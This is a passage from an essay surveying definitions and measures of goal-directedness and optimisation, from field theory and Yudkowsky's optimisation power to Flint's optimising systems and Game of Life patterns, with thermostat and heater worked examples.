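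On Babcock and McShea's account, the chance bacterium has a goal as soon as it is in a sugar gradient, which is a simple and attractive result. Thermostats are harder to explain, because two in the same room can have different targets, one set to 20 degrees and the other to 25. A lamp attracts a moth and repels a cockroach. A field can provide information about where things are, but what a system does with that information depends on the system. Babcock and McShea accept that a field isn't sufficient, since most things in the Milky Way don't navigate by it. Their further claim that only the field directs is hard to reconcile with the moth and the cockroach.

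The usual objection to field theory is that it counts too many things as goal-directed. Babcock and McShea accept that a ball rolling to the bottom of a bowl is minimally goal-directed, and treat the sloping bank of a lake as a field that directs rainwater into the lake. García-Valdecasas (2025), in *Living systems are targeted*, objects that the theory ignores the difference between *terminal* processes, which run towards greater entropy, and *targeted* ones, which use terminal processes to stay away from equilibrium. The ball and a cooling house are terminal, while the bacterium is targeted and also produces some of its own guidance.

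Babcock and McShea reply that "field" is no broader than "mechanism", which biologists use without complaint, but biologists don't use "mechanism" to decide which systems have goals. The better defence is that goal-directedness comes in degrees. Even then, systems may not rank as intended, as with the marble in a very deep bowl, and the ball's simplicity is only a rough guide to how goal-directed it is.

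### Can an assigned target become a machine's own goal?

The strongest argument against machines having their own goals is that nothing is at stake for them. A thermostat is no worse off at 5 degrees than at 20, and its owner can change the target without affecting anything else about it, whereas a bacterium cannot replace its need for energy with another need. *Artificial intelligence is algorithmic mimicry* (2023) applies this argument to AI, claiming that an organism's primary goal is to stay alive and that machines have no such drive of their own. *Conscious enactive computation* (2018) describes a related distinction by Froese and Ziemke, in which a dishwasher on a timer has behavioural autonomy because it controls what it does, but only living systems have constitutive autonomy, because they also produce themselves.

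The strongest opposing argument is that a target's origin doesn't decide whose it is. No animal chose its body temperature, and a patient who takes up running on a doctor's orders can come to want to run. A target may also have no owner. If a cat knocks the dial to 27 degrees while everyone is away, the heating holds the house at 27, although nobody wants that. The weapon with unintended victims that worried Rosenblueth and Wiener is a more serious example. McShea and Babcock go further and reject the division between living systems with purposes and non-living ones without them. In field theory, all guidance is external, so a self-driving car following satellite signals, an example from *Field goals*, is directed from outside in the same way as a turtle following the Earth's magnetic field.

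In *Organisms as Agents*, Nahas (2025) argues that behaviourists, cyberneticians and evolutionary biologists all came to doubt the distinction because they modelled organisms on artefacts. That may explain the doubt, but it doesn't refute the case of the cat. The two sides are partly answering different questions. Predicting what temperature the house will reach requires knowing where the dial is, whoever moved it. Whether that temperature is good or bad for the heating system itself is a separate question, which can't be answered without knowing whether the system depends on it.

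The definition of closure doesn't require living material. López-Díaz and Gershenson say that a synthetic system could qualify as an agent if it regenerated its own constraints, had its own standards of viability and anticipated changes in its surroundings. Mossio and Bich think closure outside biology is very unlikely, because only complex chemistry could achieve it, and they would consider such a system a borderline case of life.

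Suppose engineers built a heating system that constantly remade its own pipes, burner and sensors, using reactions that work only between 15 and 25 degrees. Staying within that range would be the system's own goal. A thermostat setting of 20 would still be the owner's choice. If the owner turned the dial to 10, the system would let the house cool until the reactions stopped and it could no longer rebuild itself.

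## How can the amount of optimisation be measured?

Whether 20 degrees is the thermostat's own goal or only its owner's, the heating makes that temperature far more common than it would otherwise be. The measure that Yudkowsky applied to the switch and the photon can put a number on this. In its general form in *Measuring Optimization Power*, it scores an outcome by how rarely the default dynamics would do as well:

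OP(x) = -log2 P(an outcome at least as good as x)

Here x is the outcome that occurred, P is the probability of an outcome at least as good as x under the default distribution, and the score is the *optimisation power* in bits. Suppose there are eight equally likely outcomes and a system achieves the second best. Two of the eight are at least as good, so P is 1/4 and the score is 2 bits. The best outcome scores 3 bits and the worst scores 0. Each further bit halves the probability, so at 20 bits it is about one in a million, as Yudkowsky notes in *Optimization*.

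The words "at least as good" make the measure depend on preferences. Each of the eight outcomes has a probability of 1/8, so seeing any one of them is a 3-bit surprise, even if it is the worst.

Yudkowsky treats a high score as strong evidence of an optimiser. This is usually right, but a reader of the essay pointed out an exception. If any optimiser in the area would have achieved at least 100 bits, a 10-bit outcome is evidence against one, even though it would happen by default only once in 1,024 times. Similarly, if the heating normally keeps a house within a tenth of a degree of 20, a reading of 19.3 suggests that the heating has broken down, however rare 19.3 is in an unheated house.

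Altair calls Yudkowsky's score the *absolute optimisation* of a state. His example ranks the results of three coin tosses by the number of heads. Three heads have a probability of 1/8 and score 3 bits. Two or more heads come up half the time, so two heads score 1 bit. One head scores 0.19 bits and no heads score 0. *Relative optimisation* is the later state's score minus the earlier one's, so it is 0.81 bits for going from one head to two and −0.81 bits for going back.

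A system can score some bits on this scale by chance. Three fair coins average 0.82 bits of absolute optimisation when nobody interferes with them. Altair's *Draft: The optimization toolbox* (2023) therefore adds *counterfactual optimisation*, which is a trajectory's relative optimisation minus the system's default average over a chosen set of starting states.

### Scoring a house that stays warm

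Yudkowsky's measure applies to a single outcome, whereas heating keeps a house at a temperature for months. To see how the measure might extend to this case, suppose an unheated house is near 20 degrees in 1 of every 32 hours over the year, and the only preference is for it to be near 20. One hour near 20 then scores log2 32 = 5 bits.

A house that starts near 20 degrees and stays there scores 0 for relative optimisation, because it has not moved up the ordering. Counterfactual optimisation also counts the cooling that the heating prevented. If similar houses all cool down with the heating off, each falls from 5 bits to 0, a change of -5. The heated house changes by 0, so it scores 0 - (-5) = 5 bits.

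Ten such hours score 50 bits if the hours are independent by default, because the probability that all ten are near 20 is then (1/32)^10, or one in 2^50. But temperatures carry over from one hour to the next, so an unheated house that is near 20 at noon in June will probably still be near 20 at one o'clock. If it has an even chance of staying in range each hour, the first hour adds 5 bits and each of the other nine adds 1, for a total of 14. If the chance of staying is 90%, the total is only 6.4 bits.

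With perfect insulation, the total is 5 bits whether the period is ten hours or ten years, because after the first hour the house stays at the same temperature by default. This seems right, since nothing is working to hold the temperature. At the other extreme, a house with k = 0.1 per hour cools from 20 degrees to 19.5 in about 15 minutes when it is 0 degrees outside. If the default never allows two warm hours in a row, holding the temperature for two hours has a default probability of zero and so an infinite score.

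When optimisation is summed over many hours, it is also unclear what the total describes. Yudkowsky discusses Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat the world champion in 1997. Its programmers made a one-time effort of optimisation, but the machine had to search for good moves in every game. Likewise, someone who installs a thermostat does an afternoon's work that accounts for thousands of warm hours. Altair suggests reserving "optimization power" for bits per unit of time, by analogy with power in physics. This would at least stop a device from counting as more powerful merely because it ran for longer. To measure intelligence, Yudkowsky suggests dividing the bits by the resources used. Otherwise, a program that slowly tries every possibility would get the highest score.

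### What a preference ordering leaves out

The score depends only on the order of the outcomes, not on how much better one is than another. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel, 2023) argues that the second best of three outcomes should score higher if it is almost as good as the best than if it is barely better than the worst.

Their follow-up, *Optimisation Measures* (2023), gives a counterexample in which the ordering is misleading. To apply it to the house, suppose that the house is cold, cool or warm with equal probability by default. The occupants assign these outcomes utilities of 0, 3 and 4. One heater always makes the house cool. Another makes it warm half the time and leaves it cold the other half. The reliable heater scores 0.58 bits, because two of the three outcomes are at least as good as cool. The unreliable heater scores 1.58 bits when it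 works and 0 when it doesn't, an average of 0.79. It therefore gets the higher score, although its expected utility is 2 and the reliable heater's is 3.

*Some problems with ordinal optimization frame* (2024) makes the general point that an ordering cannot rank gambles of this kind. An ordering also doesn't determine whether one very good hour makes up for two poor ones. Averaging or adding up the bits answers both questions, but only by treating the bits as utilities. In the example, warm scores one bit more than cool, because one outcome in three is at least as good as warm and two in three are at least as good as cool, but the occupants hardly mind which they get.

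Altair replies that utilities belong to the theory of agents. An agent needs them to choose between actions with uncertain results, whereas optimisation is only movement up an ordering. In natural selection, for instance, variants arise and some die, but nothing compares gambles. The reply works for a single trajectory without randomness, which is the setting Altair studies, but it doesn't help someone choosing between the two heaters.

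MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel tried to repair this by replacing the share of default probability with a share of default utility. They measured every utility from the worst outcome upwards, then asked what fraction of the default total comes from outcomes at least as good as the one achieved. Suppose three equally likely outcomes have utilities of 0, 1 and 2. The best provides two thirds of the total, so achieving it scores 0.58 bits. Adding a fourth outcome that has a utility of minus 1,000 but cannot happen raises that score to 1.58 bits, even though the possible outcomes and their probabilities are the same. They rejected the measure because of this sensitivity, although they thought a terrible impossible outcome would push the score towards zero, when their formula pushes it towards Yudkowsky's score.

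### Utility as description length

John Wentworth (2021), in *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization*, gets from utilities to bits by another route. An efficient code uses short descriptions for likely outcomes and long ones for unlikely outcomes, and the best length for an outcome with probability p is log2(1/p) bits. Wentworth turns preferences into a code by imagining a model of the world in which better outcomes are more likely:

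P(x) proportional to 2^(a × u(x))

Here u is the utility function and a is any positive number. Describing an outcome x then takes a fixed number of bits minus a × u(x). Raising expected utility shortens the average description proportionally, so maximising expected utility is the same as minimising the average description length.

For example, suppose a is 1, a warm house has a utility of 1 and a cold house has a utility of 0. The model gives them probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3, so describing a warm house takes 0.58 bits and describing a cold one takes 1.58. Heating the house therefore saves 1 bit. But utilities have no natural unit, so 10 and 0 represent the same preferences as 1 and 0. With 10 and 0, the descriptions take 0.001 and 10.001 bits, and heating the same house saves 10 bits. Wentworth points out this freedom in the choice of a. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel conclude that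 the equivalence is exact but doesn't measure an amount of optimisation, because the bits saved are just relabelled units of utility.

The equivalence is more useful as a way to interpret optimisation. The average description length is the entropy of the outcomes plus their *divergence* (Kullback-Leibler divergence) from the model. The divergence is the number of extra bits a code needs when the outcomes follow a different distribution from the one it was designed for. An expected-utility maximiser therefore makes the world more predictable and more like a particular model. These two aims can conflict. In the first version of the example, a house that is warm two thirds of the time matches the model perfectly but takes 0.92 bits to describe on average, while a house that is always warm takes 0.58. Optimising reduces to making the world match the model only if the entropy is fixed.

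### Six requirements that leave only expected utility

Claude Shannon had derived the formula for entropy from a short list of properties that a measure of information ought to have. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel tried the same approach in *Optimisation Measures*. Their measure takes a default distribution, the distribution that the system achieves and a utility function, and returns a score. They wanted it to have six properties:

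- *Continuity*: small changes in the probabilities or utilities change the score only slightly.
- *Invariance under positive scaling*: multiplying every utility by the same positive number leaves the score unchanged.
- *Invariance under translation*: adding the same number to every utility leaves the score unchanged.
- *Zero for unchanged expected utility*: a system that does no better or worse than the default on average scores 0.
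- *Strict monotonicity*: of two achieved distributions, the one with higher expected utility gets the higher score.
- *Convex-linearity*: if a coin toss decides between two actions, the score is the average of the two actions' scores, and a biased coin gives a correspondingly weighted average.

They added a seventh, informal wish, that the measure should be interesting and not weird.

Yudkowsky's measure satisfies convex-linearity and both kinds of invariance, but not the other three. The two heaters show that it violates strict monotonicity. In the same example, a house left to its default averages 0.72 bits when it should score 0. The measure isn't continuous either. If the occupants gradually come to like a cold house as much as a cool one, the score for a cool house stays at 0.58 bits until they become indifferent, then drops to 0.

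Altair's earlier proposal, from 2012, amounts to dividing the gain in expected utility by the size of the default expected utility. It has a different weakness, which is that adding the same constant to every utility changes the score. A rise from 10 to 12 scores 0.2, but if someone adds 90 to every utility, the same improvement is a rise from 100 to 102 and scores 0.02.

MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel proved that any measure with all six properties has the form

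score = c × (expected utility achieved - expected utility by default)

The positive number c can depend on the default distribution and the preferences, but not on what the system achieved. The proof takes three steps:

1. Convex-linearity means that the score of a distribution is the average of scores for single outcomes.
2. By strict monotonicity, averages of these outcome scores rank all distributions in the same order as expected utility does. A theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern says that two sets of numbers can do this only if one is a rescaled and shifted version of the other. The outcome scores are therefore utilities in different units.
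3. A system that matches the default must score 0, which fixes the shift.

One could, for instance, divide by the difference in utility between the best and worst outcomes. The reliable heater then scores 0.17, and the unreliable one scores minus 0.08 because it does slightly worse than the default. These scores are sensible, but they add no information beyond the expected utilities.

The theorem must exclude utility functions that rate all outcomes equally, because the six properties are inconsistent otherwise. Every score for such a function must be 0. Any other utility function approaches one of these as we scale it down, and scaling is not supposed to change the score. Continuity would therefore force every score to be 0, which contradicts strict monotonicity.

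MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel treat the result as moderately strong evidence against finding an interesting measure with all six properties, though they allow that an ingenious choice of c might still produce one. Alternatively, one of the properties may be a mistake. A commenter imagines wanting as much income as possible and choosing between a menial job and an armed robbery, where the job pays more than getting away with the robbery. Strict monotonicity gives the job the higher score, though the robbery is much harder to pull off. A reply suggested that we may want to credit only useful optimisation. That seems fair, but the measure would then track benefit rather than difficulty, and Yudkowsky's bits of improbability were closer to a measure of difficulty.

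### The least disturbance that would do as well

Scott Garrabrant, a researcher in agent foundations, suggested giving up convex-linearity. His measure starts from how much an action disturbs the world, regardless of anyone's goals. The amount of optimisation is the smallest disturbance that would have produced a result at least as good. Disturbance here means the divergence between the default distribution p and a new distribution q:

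D(q‖p) = sum of q × log2(q/p)

Take a fair coin for which heads is better, and suppose that somebody weights it so that it lands heads with probability 0.8. No smaller disturbance would do as well, so the score is

0.8 × log2(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 × log2(0.2/0.5) = 0.28 bits

Divergence is not symmetrical, and *Optimisation Measures* prints the formula the other way round, as D(p‖q), which gives 0.32 bits for the same coin. If the coin always lands heads, D(p‖q) is infinite, while D(q‖p) is 1 bit, the same as Yudkowsky's measure. Because its score stays finite, D(q‖p) is more useful for systems that hold a state almost perfectly. If heating raises the share of hours near 20 degrees from 1 in 32 to 31 in 32, D(q‖p) is 4.6 bits for a typical hour, and it approaches 5 bits as the heating becomes perfectly reliable.

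Garrabrant's measure doesn't count wasted effort. Suppose the person who weights the coin also forces a second coin, which nobody cares about, to land heads. This adds a full bit of disturbance, but leaving the second coin alone would have been just as good, so the score stays at 0.28 bits. The reliable heater also wastes effort, though less obviously. Making the house cool every time is a disturbance of 1.58 bits, because it rules out two of the three default outcomes. But a house that is warm 48% of the time, cool 36% and cold 16% has the same expected utility of 3 and takes only 0.12 bits of disturbance, so the heater's score is 0.12 bits.

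The measure as first stated gives 0 to any action that makes things worse. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel extend it with negative scores, based on the least disturbance that would restore the default level of expected utility. They show that the extended measure has every property on their list except convex-linearity. In the coin example, a fair coin scores 0 and one that always lands heads scores 1 bit. Tossing another fair coin to choose between them gives heads with probability 0.75, which scores 0.19 bits instead of the 0.5 that convex-linearity requires.

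The drawback of giving up convex-linearity is that single outcomes no longer have scores. We can say how much optimisation went into the weighted coin, but not into a particular toss. This hardly matters for a thermostat, which we judge by how the temperature behaves over a winter. But a winter is a long sequence of events, and MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel leave open how scores should combine over a sequence.

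### Does complete knowledge remove the bits?

Every measure so far compares an outcome with a default distribution, and some critics doubt that this distribution describes anything real. *Probability Infects Concepts it Touches* questions whether an asteroid's collision can be called improbable when astronomers can predict its path years in advance. A good enough predictor would not have been surprised by the success of Tesla and SpaceX either. Garrett Baker raised the same objection under *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, saying that nothing would be an optimiser to someone who knew everything.

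Altair replies that this misreads the measure. The probability in the formula is the probability if there were no optimiser. Someone who knows that the heating works isn't surprised to find the house at 20 degrees, but can still work out how surprising that would be without heating. The same discussion gives the example of a room-tidying robot. Its builder believes that without the robot, the room would have only a 1 in 2,048 chance of being tidy, so the robot scores 11 bits if it tidies the room. If the builder were even more certain that the room would stay untidy without the robot, the score would be higher, not lower.

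This answers the objection as stated, but complete knowledge causes another problem. If the builder knew exactly what would happen without the robot, the default distribution would contain a single outcome, so anything better would score infinitely many bits and anything else would score 0.

Variation can come from the situations themselves as well as from an observer's ignorance. An unheated house is near 20 degrees in 1 hour out of 32, a frequency that a data logger could record regardless of what anyone knew about the weather. A defender of the measure proposed a similar controlled experiment for the robot, in which someone sets up the same messy room twice and puts the robot in it only once. Repeating this with many rooms and counting the outcomes without the robot would give the default distribution. The bits therefore need not be "in the mind", but they describe a class of situations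 rather than one event, and somebody has to choose the class. For example, a thermostat scores more bits if the class is Siberian winters than if it is Sicilian winters.

### Easy actions and rare outcomes

Even with a fixed class of situations, the score depends on what replaces the optimiser. In the coin-toss example, a furnace running at random keeps the house within half a degree of 20 for about one hour in eleven, so controlling it properly scores about 3.5 bits an hour. If the furnace is instead off on the same day, the house cannot be at 20 degrees and the score is infinite.

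A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* illustrates the problem by imagining two buttons, one that brings about the best possible world and one that produces a taco. Both are equally easy to press, but pressing the first scores far higher on Yudkowsky's measure. Similarly, getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert, so a person's score can depend mostly on where they are. The default distribution could include such facts, but the commenter argues that working out the right default is then "the entire problem", because it requires already knowing what makes some tasks harder than others.

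Yudkowsky's essay gives a partial answer, which is to score the plan instead of the outcome. If we know the likely consequences of each plan and have a utility function, we can calculate what share of the possible plans have at least as much expected utility as the chosen one. With two buttons, pressing the better one scores 1 bit.

The two scores correspond to the two kinds of default for the furnace. Suppose the world would turn out that well once in a million times if nobody were there to press a button. The press then scores 20 bits compared with an absent person, and 1 bit compared with a person who presses a button at random. Both figures are correct, and the 19-bit difference reflects the work of whoever built the button. A number of bits is therefore meaningless without a description of the alternative, but the case doesn't refute the measure. Scoring plans also requires a way to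 count them. If there were ten taco buttons instead of one, pressing the right button would score 3.5 bits, though it would be no harder for someone who could read the labels.

None of these scores measures effort. A commenter on Wentworth's essay imagines ten heavy rocks and a wall with ten rows of ten cubby-holes. One person wants the rocks in the bottom row and another wants them in the top. If each hole holds one rock, there are about 17 trillion ways to place them, so either result scores 44 bits, but filling the top row takes much more lifting. Wentworth replies that the energy matters because one could have used it to improve something else, so the score should cover everything the energy could have affected, not only the positions of the rocks. This may be right in principle, but it replaces a simple count with a calculation over much of the world.

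### Taking the optimiser out

All this assumes that we know what to remove. In one of Yudkowsky's examples, a friend drives a visitor to the airport in a city the visitor doesn't know. The visitor can't predict any of the turns, but can predict that they will reach the airport. To score the friend, we imagine a driver who turns at random. *Meaning and Agency*, an essay that a commenter quotes under *Optimisation Measures*, objects that this default is artificial, because the visitor's actual beliefs imply that the car will get to the airport whichever way it turns next. To construct the default, the visitor has to forget that the friend is trying to get there while remembering everything else about the city. Doing this in general would require a way to detect agents first. On this view, we can use the measure only to check something we already suspect is an optimiser.

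Backups are a problem for definitions that compare a system with its absence. Suppose a house has a furnace and a second heater that starts only if the furnace fails. Without the furnace, the house would still stay near 20 degrees, so the furnace scores 0 bits even though it does all the heating. *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization* uses such cases against these definitions. The title refers to the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who imagined people who choose freely although a hidden device would have forced the same choice on them.

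Removing both heaters brings back the 5 bits an hour. But we remove the second heater because we already regard it as another optimiser. We leave the insulation in the walls, even though it also helps to keep the house warm.

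## When is a physical process an optimising system?

To score the furnace, we had to decide what to take out of the house. Alex Flint avoids that decision by leaving everything in. *The ground of optimization*, Flint's 2020 essay, treats the air, walls, furnace, thermostat and fuel as one physical system and asks only how it changes over time. It is an *optimising system* if

- it tends to evolve towards a target set from any state in a larger basin of attraction;
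- it keeps this tendency, with the same target set, despite perturbations.

The heated house is an optimising system. Its target set is a narrow band around 20 degrees, and its basin includes every temperature from which the heating can return the house to that band.

Flint's definition does not include what a system would do by default. It identifies optimising systems mainly by their robustness, whereas Yudkowsky's measure depends on how improbable the result is. Under Flint's definition, the unheated house is therefore also an optimising system, with the outdoor temperature as its target, even though its temperature goes there by default.

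Flint describes optimising systems along three dimensions:

- *Robustness* is how many aspects of the system one can disturb, and how far, before it loses its tendency.
- *Duality* is how clearly the system divides into a part that does the optimising and a part that it acts on.
- *Retargetability* is whether a microscopic change can give the system a different target set and leave it just as good at getting there.

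Changing a few bits in a digital thermostat's memory shifts the temperature the heated house settles at, but no change that small would alter the temperature the unheated house settles at.

### A program that recovers from a wrong number

Flint's first example is a computer program that finds the square root of two by *gradient descent*, which means moving an estimate downhill, step by step, on a function whose lowest point is the answer. The function here is (x² - 2)², and its slope at x is 4x(x² - 2). Each step subtracts a thousandth of the slope:

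x_new = x - 0.001 × 4x(x² - 2)

The slope at the starting estimate of 1 is -4, so the next estimate is 1.004. The estimate reaches 1.29 after 100 steps and 1.39 after 200, and eventually settles at 1.41421.

Suppose that at step 200 someone opens a debugger and overwrites the estimate with 3. The slope there is 84, so the next estimate is 2.916. The estimate falls to 1.54 after another 100 steps and 1.42 after 300, and given enough time the program prints the same answer it would have printed without the change. Flint stresses how unusual this is. If someone overwrites an important variable while a web server is handling a request, the server will probably crash or return something wrong. Gradient descent is robust only to changes in its estimate, though, and overwriting its code would ruin it too.

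The program as printed reaches the square root of two from only some starting points, although Flint counts every number the computer can represent. A start at -1 leads to minus the square root of two, where the function is equally low. A start at exactly 0 stays there because the slope is zero. From starts above about 22.4, each step overshoots by more than the last and the estimates grow without limit. Positive starts below about 15.9 all lead to the right answer, while those between 15.9 and 22.4 may end at either root.

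Flint insists on using the physical states of the whole computer as the state space, though the number line would be a natural choice. The tendency to return belongs to the computer running the program, and the number line contains only the estimate, which does nothing by itself.

### Balls, robots and trees

A ball in a valley is an optimising system. Its target set is the bottom and its basin is the valley. The ball still reaches the bottom if someone moves it or changes its speed on the way, but not if someone reshapes it into a cube.

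Flint then adds a robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom. A barrier across the slope would stop the ball alone, but the robot can lift the ball over it, so the new system recovers from more kinds of disturbance. It is also fragile in new ways. Flipping a single bit in the robot's memory might disable it, and another small change might reverse a sign in its code, so that it carries the ball to the highest point instead. Flint suggests that this second kind of fragility, where the system stays robust but pursues a different goal, has something to do with being an agent.

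Flint places the ball and the robot on a scale of increasing robustness, with no sharp line between them. There may be no single answer to which is more robust, because the ranking depends on which disturbances one counts. The robot is better at getting past barriers, but radiation that flips bits disrupts it more than it disrupts a ball in a plain valley.

A tree growing in a sealed region 100 metres on each side is the example least like a machine. Most arrangements of the atoms in that region would be a thin gas, and only a tiny fraction contain a living tree. From any arrangement that does, including those with just a seed in the ground, the system tends towards a tree of maximum size. If someone moves the soil, strips leaves or cuts off a branch, the tree will still reach full size, but with a different shape. Many trees will sprout again even when cut down at the base.

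No separate part of the tree is responsible for its growth. Natural selection produced the seed but doesn't drive this particular tree to grow. The DNA can't be singled out either, because every cell has its own copy and damaging a few copies makes no difference to the tree. DNA also does nothing without the machinery of the cell. Flint concludes that a tree is an optimising system with no duality. It is also hard to retarget, because changing the shape of its leaves would mean editing the DNA in all its cells at once.

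Billiard balls bouncing around a table are an optimising system if the state space includes velocities, as it does for the ball in the valley. The states in which every ball is at rest are a small part of that space, and friction brings the balls there whichever one somebody moves. Flint treats billiard balls as a negative example because moving one while the others are bouncing changes the arrangement in which they all come to rest, which seems to leave no target set that they reach despite perturbations. This shows only that the table is not an optimising system for any particular arrangement.

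The satellite raises a similar problem. Flint excludes it because it doesn't return to its old orbit after a push, but a reader of the essay pointed out that drag slowly brings satellites down, so wreckage on the ground is a target that they approach from a wide range of orbits. If the satellite has thrusters that correct its course, the target is its original orbit, and drag is the perturbation. Flint also cites a satellite in orbit as a limit cycle, an attractor that repeats the same sequence of states. That must be a mistake, because an orbit that doesn't recover from a push isn't an attractor.

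Whether something is an optimising system depends on the target set one has in mind. Once someone names a target, though, whether the system returns to it depends only on how the system behaves.

### The bottle cap and the liver

In *Bottle caps aren't optimisers* (2018), AI alignment researcher Daniel Filan argues against definitions under which a system optimises a quantity to the extent that the quantity is much higher than it would be if the system didn't exist or did something random. Filan wanted a definition that people could check against a program's source code, partly because someone training a neural network might unknowingly select one that does its own optimisation.

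Abram Demski suggested the example of a bottle cap. Without a cap, the water in a bottle would evaporate or spill, so the definition implies that the cap optimises for water staying in the bottle. Filan replies that the cap is only a rigid object, and that the optimiser was whoever designed it. This example could be excluded by requiring that an optimiser have no simpler description, so Filan offers a harder one. A person without a liver would die and stop earning money. Given how the rest of the body works, it is hard to think of anything the liver could do that would raise the person's bank balance much further. The definition therefore implies that the liver optimises the bank balance, but it seems more accurate to say that it removes toxins and makes proteins.

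Flint's definition excludes the bottle cap because its target set is no smaller than its basin of attraction. All the water ends up inside the bottle only if it starts there. If someone moves one molecule outside, nothing brings it back. *The ground of optimization* compares this with a rock on a beach, whose molecules stay bound together without having gathered from a wider range of positions.

An optimising system must return to its target set from at least some states outside it, so staying in the set is not enough. A perfectly insulated house isn't an optimising system for 20 degrees, because it would stay at 17 just as firmly. Its insulation could still score highly on a measure that compares what happens with the insulation to what would happen without it.

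One reader objected that Flint gets this result by choosing a small basin. If a bottle in a sealed room had a special cap that let water molecules in but not out, every water molecule in the room would eventually end up in the bottle. Deciding beforehand that the basin was the inside of the bottle would wrongly exclude this system as well. But the basin is defined as all the states that lead to the target, so it is the whole room for the special cap and only the inside of the bottle for an ordinary one. The special cap would also be a version of Maxwell's demon, so it would need a source of energy.

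Flint treats the liver differently, taking the system to be the person together with the economy. This system tends towards a higher bank balance despite a fair range of setbacks. The liver is necessary for that, but Flint rejects the question of whether the liver is the optimiser, which is like asking whether the planet or the star does the orbiting.

This seems to give up too much. Filan gives a definite answer, that the liver in a sense optimises some aspects of digestion but not income. An account that doesn't distinguish these cases is missing something about how a system's parts contribute to its targets.

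### Is this more than an attractor?

The most direct criticism is that the definition is old. A reviewer of *The ground of optimization* points out that it describes what mathematicians call an attractor, and that the words "despite perturbations" add nothing. By definition, a system inside the basin reaches the target, so a disturbance that leaves it there can't prevent that. Flint acknowledges the connection to attractors.

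The reviewer is right about the definition, at least if the state space includes everything that someone might disturb. That still leaves the proposal to describe systems by how large their basins of attraction are and how easily the target can be moved. Textbooks on dynamical systems cover methods for studying basins, but they wouldn't usually cover whether a robot and a ball can be divided into an engine and an object.

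The reviewer's more serious complaint is that the definition leaves out learning. An agent can steer many different worlds towards its goal without knowing in advance which one it is in. Bacteria that spread through a population and a climate that warms itself are also optimising systems, but they require very different responses than a capable AI system does, so calling them all risks from optimisation doesn't help much. Flint agrees that goal-directed agents are a narrower class, but the reviewer objects that the essay never explains what distinguishes them from other optimising systems.

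Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, made a suggestion that partly fills this gap, and Flint welcomed it. An object solves a task if adding it to the task's environment creates an optimising system for the task's target set. The more tasks it can solve, and the more varied they are, the more general it is. By this standard, integral action is more general than the heater that calculates its output from k = 0.1, because it can bring houses with quite different draughts to 20 degrees. But because the standard counts only results, it doesn't distinguish a controller that detects what kind of house it is in from one whose fixed response happens to suit many houses, and that difference was the reviewer's main concern.

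Another objection is that the definition requires time. A program could find the lowest point of a function by algebra, solving for where the slope is zero and printing the answer. It has no estimate that gradually improves, and nothing corrects the answer if somebody overwrites it afterwards. Yet it solves the same problem as gradient descent, and that problem is defined without reference to time. Another reader replied that a one-shot solver relies entirely on an internal model instead of trial and correction.

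That reply describes the difference well, but it doesn't make the solver fit the definition. The solver does fit if we look at the physical computer, because the output cell ends up containing the answer whatever it held before, which gives the process a broad basin and a small target. But a program that writes 1.41421 into the cell without calculating anything fits for the same reason, so this isn't a useful way to include the solver.

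### How small is a small target?

A related objection is that adding enough *dummy dimensions* can make any system with a target look like an extremely powerful optimiser. Dummy dimensions are extra variables that the system's dynamics reset to zero at every step. Adding ten that can each be 0 or 1 gives the basin 1,024 times as many states but leaves the target set the same size.

Flint's insistence on physical states rules out variables that exist only on paper, but not real ones. The reader who raised the objection also described a program that repeatedly sets a number in memory to zero. If the number takes up 64 bits, the basin is 2^64 times larger than the target. Doubling the number of bits squares that ratio without making the task any harder in the ordinary sense. The reader suggested choosing the simplest adequate state space, or accounting for how many other systems share the same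 target, but doubted that observers with different assumptions would always agree.

So "small" needs a measure. For temperatures, one could use the width of the range in degrees. If a house can recover from any temperature between 0 and 40 degrees, a one-degree target band is 1/40 of its basin. If the state also includes the temperature of the walls, with the same limits, the target is 1/1600 of the basin, even though the heating works no better than before.

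A more basic problem appears at the finest level of description. In the standard physics of a closed system, two different complete states never become the same state later, so a million possible states remain a million possible states. A target set that absorbs the whole basin therefore can't be smaller than the basin. A reader made essentially this objection using fungal spores in a sealed container of soil, noting that once heat and waste are included, there are more ways to arrange the atoms after a mushroom has grown than before.

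The definition can meet this objection only if the description leaves something out. Flint describes the tree by how the atoms are arranged in space. A growing tree can narrow the range of arrangements because it gives off heat, which widens the range of the atoms' velocities. Similarly, the band around 20 degrees is a narrow part of the range of indoor temperatures, but a warm house has more possible molecular states than a cold one. So Flint's definition depends on the level of description, even though the essay presents the physical states themselves as a way to avoid that kind of choice.

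The universe as a whole tends towards maximum entropy, but Flint classes it as at most an extremely weak optimising system. Almost all its possible states already have nearly maximum entropy, so the target is nearly as large as the basin and is easy to reach, like a dartboard that covers the whole wall. One reader thought that a system which gets nearly everything into its target must be a strong optimiser, but this confuses the size of the target with success in reaching it.

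Some goals have no target set. A driver who wants to go as fast as possible will always try to go faster, and Flint's example of earning money has no upper limit. Several readers proposed replacing the target set with a utility function that tends to rise. Flint worried that anything a system does fits some ordering, so every system would qualify unless the ordering also had to be simple. The definition would then need a measure of how tightly the ordering constrains the system, which is another form of the problem of size.

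### Robust patterns in the Game of Life

Definitions of this kind are easier to test in a world with exact rules. *Optimization Concepts in the Game of Life* (Kumar and Krakovna, 2021) uses John Conway's Game of Life, which takes place on an infinite grid of cells, each alive or dead. At every step, a live cell survives if it has two or three live neighbours, and a dead cell comes alive if it has exactly three. The rules don't divide the grid into agents and surroundings, so Kumar and Krakovna had to define that division themselves.

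They treat an agent as a pattern with finitely many live cells, and its surroundings, or *context*, as another pattern. To combine them, they cut a hole in the context and paste the agent into it. This makes it possible to ask what the same agent would do elsewhere, in a world where otherwise only one thing ever happens. With p for the pattern, C for a set of contexts and P for a set of target boards:

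p is *robust* for P within C if, for every context in C, the board that starts with p pasted into that context eventually reaches P.

The main example is the *eater*, a small pattern that doesn't change when left alone. A *glider* is a group of five live cells that travels diagonally across the grid. When a glider hits an eater in the right way, the glider disappears and the eater recovers its shape within a few steps. Let C contain 100 boards, each with an eater and one glider on such a collision course, starting at a different distance. Let P contain one board with only the eater. All 100 boards in C lead to the board in P, so the eater is robust for P within C.

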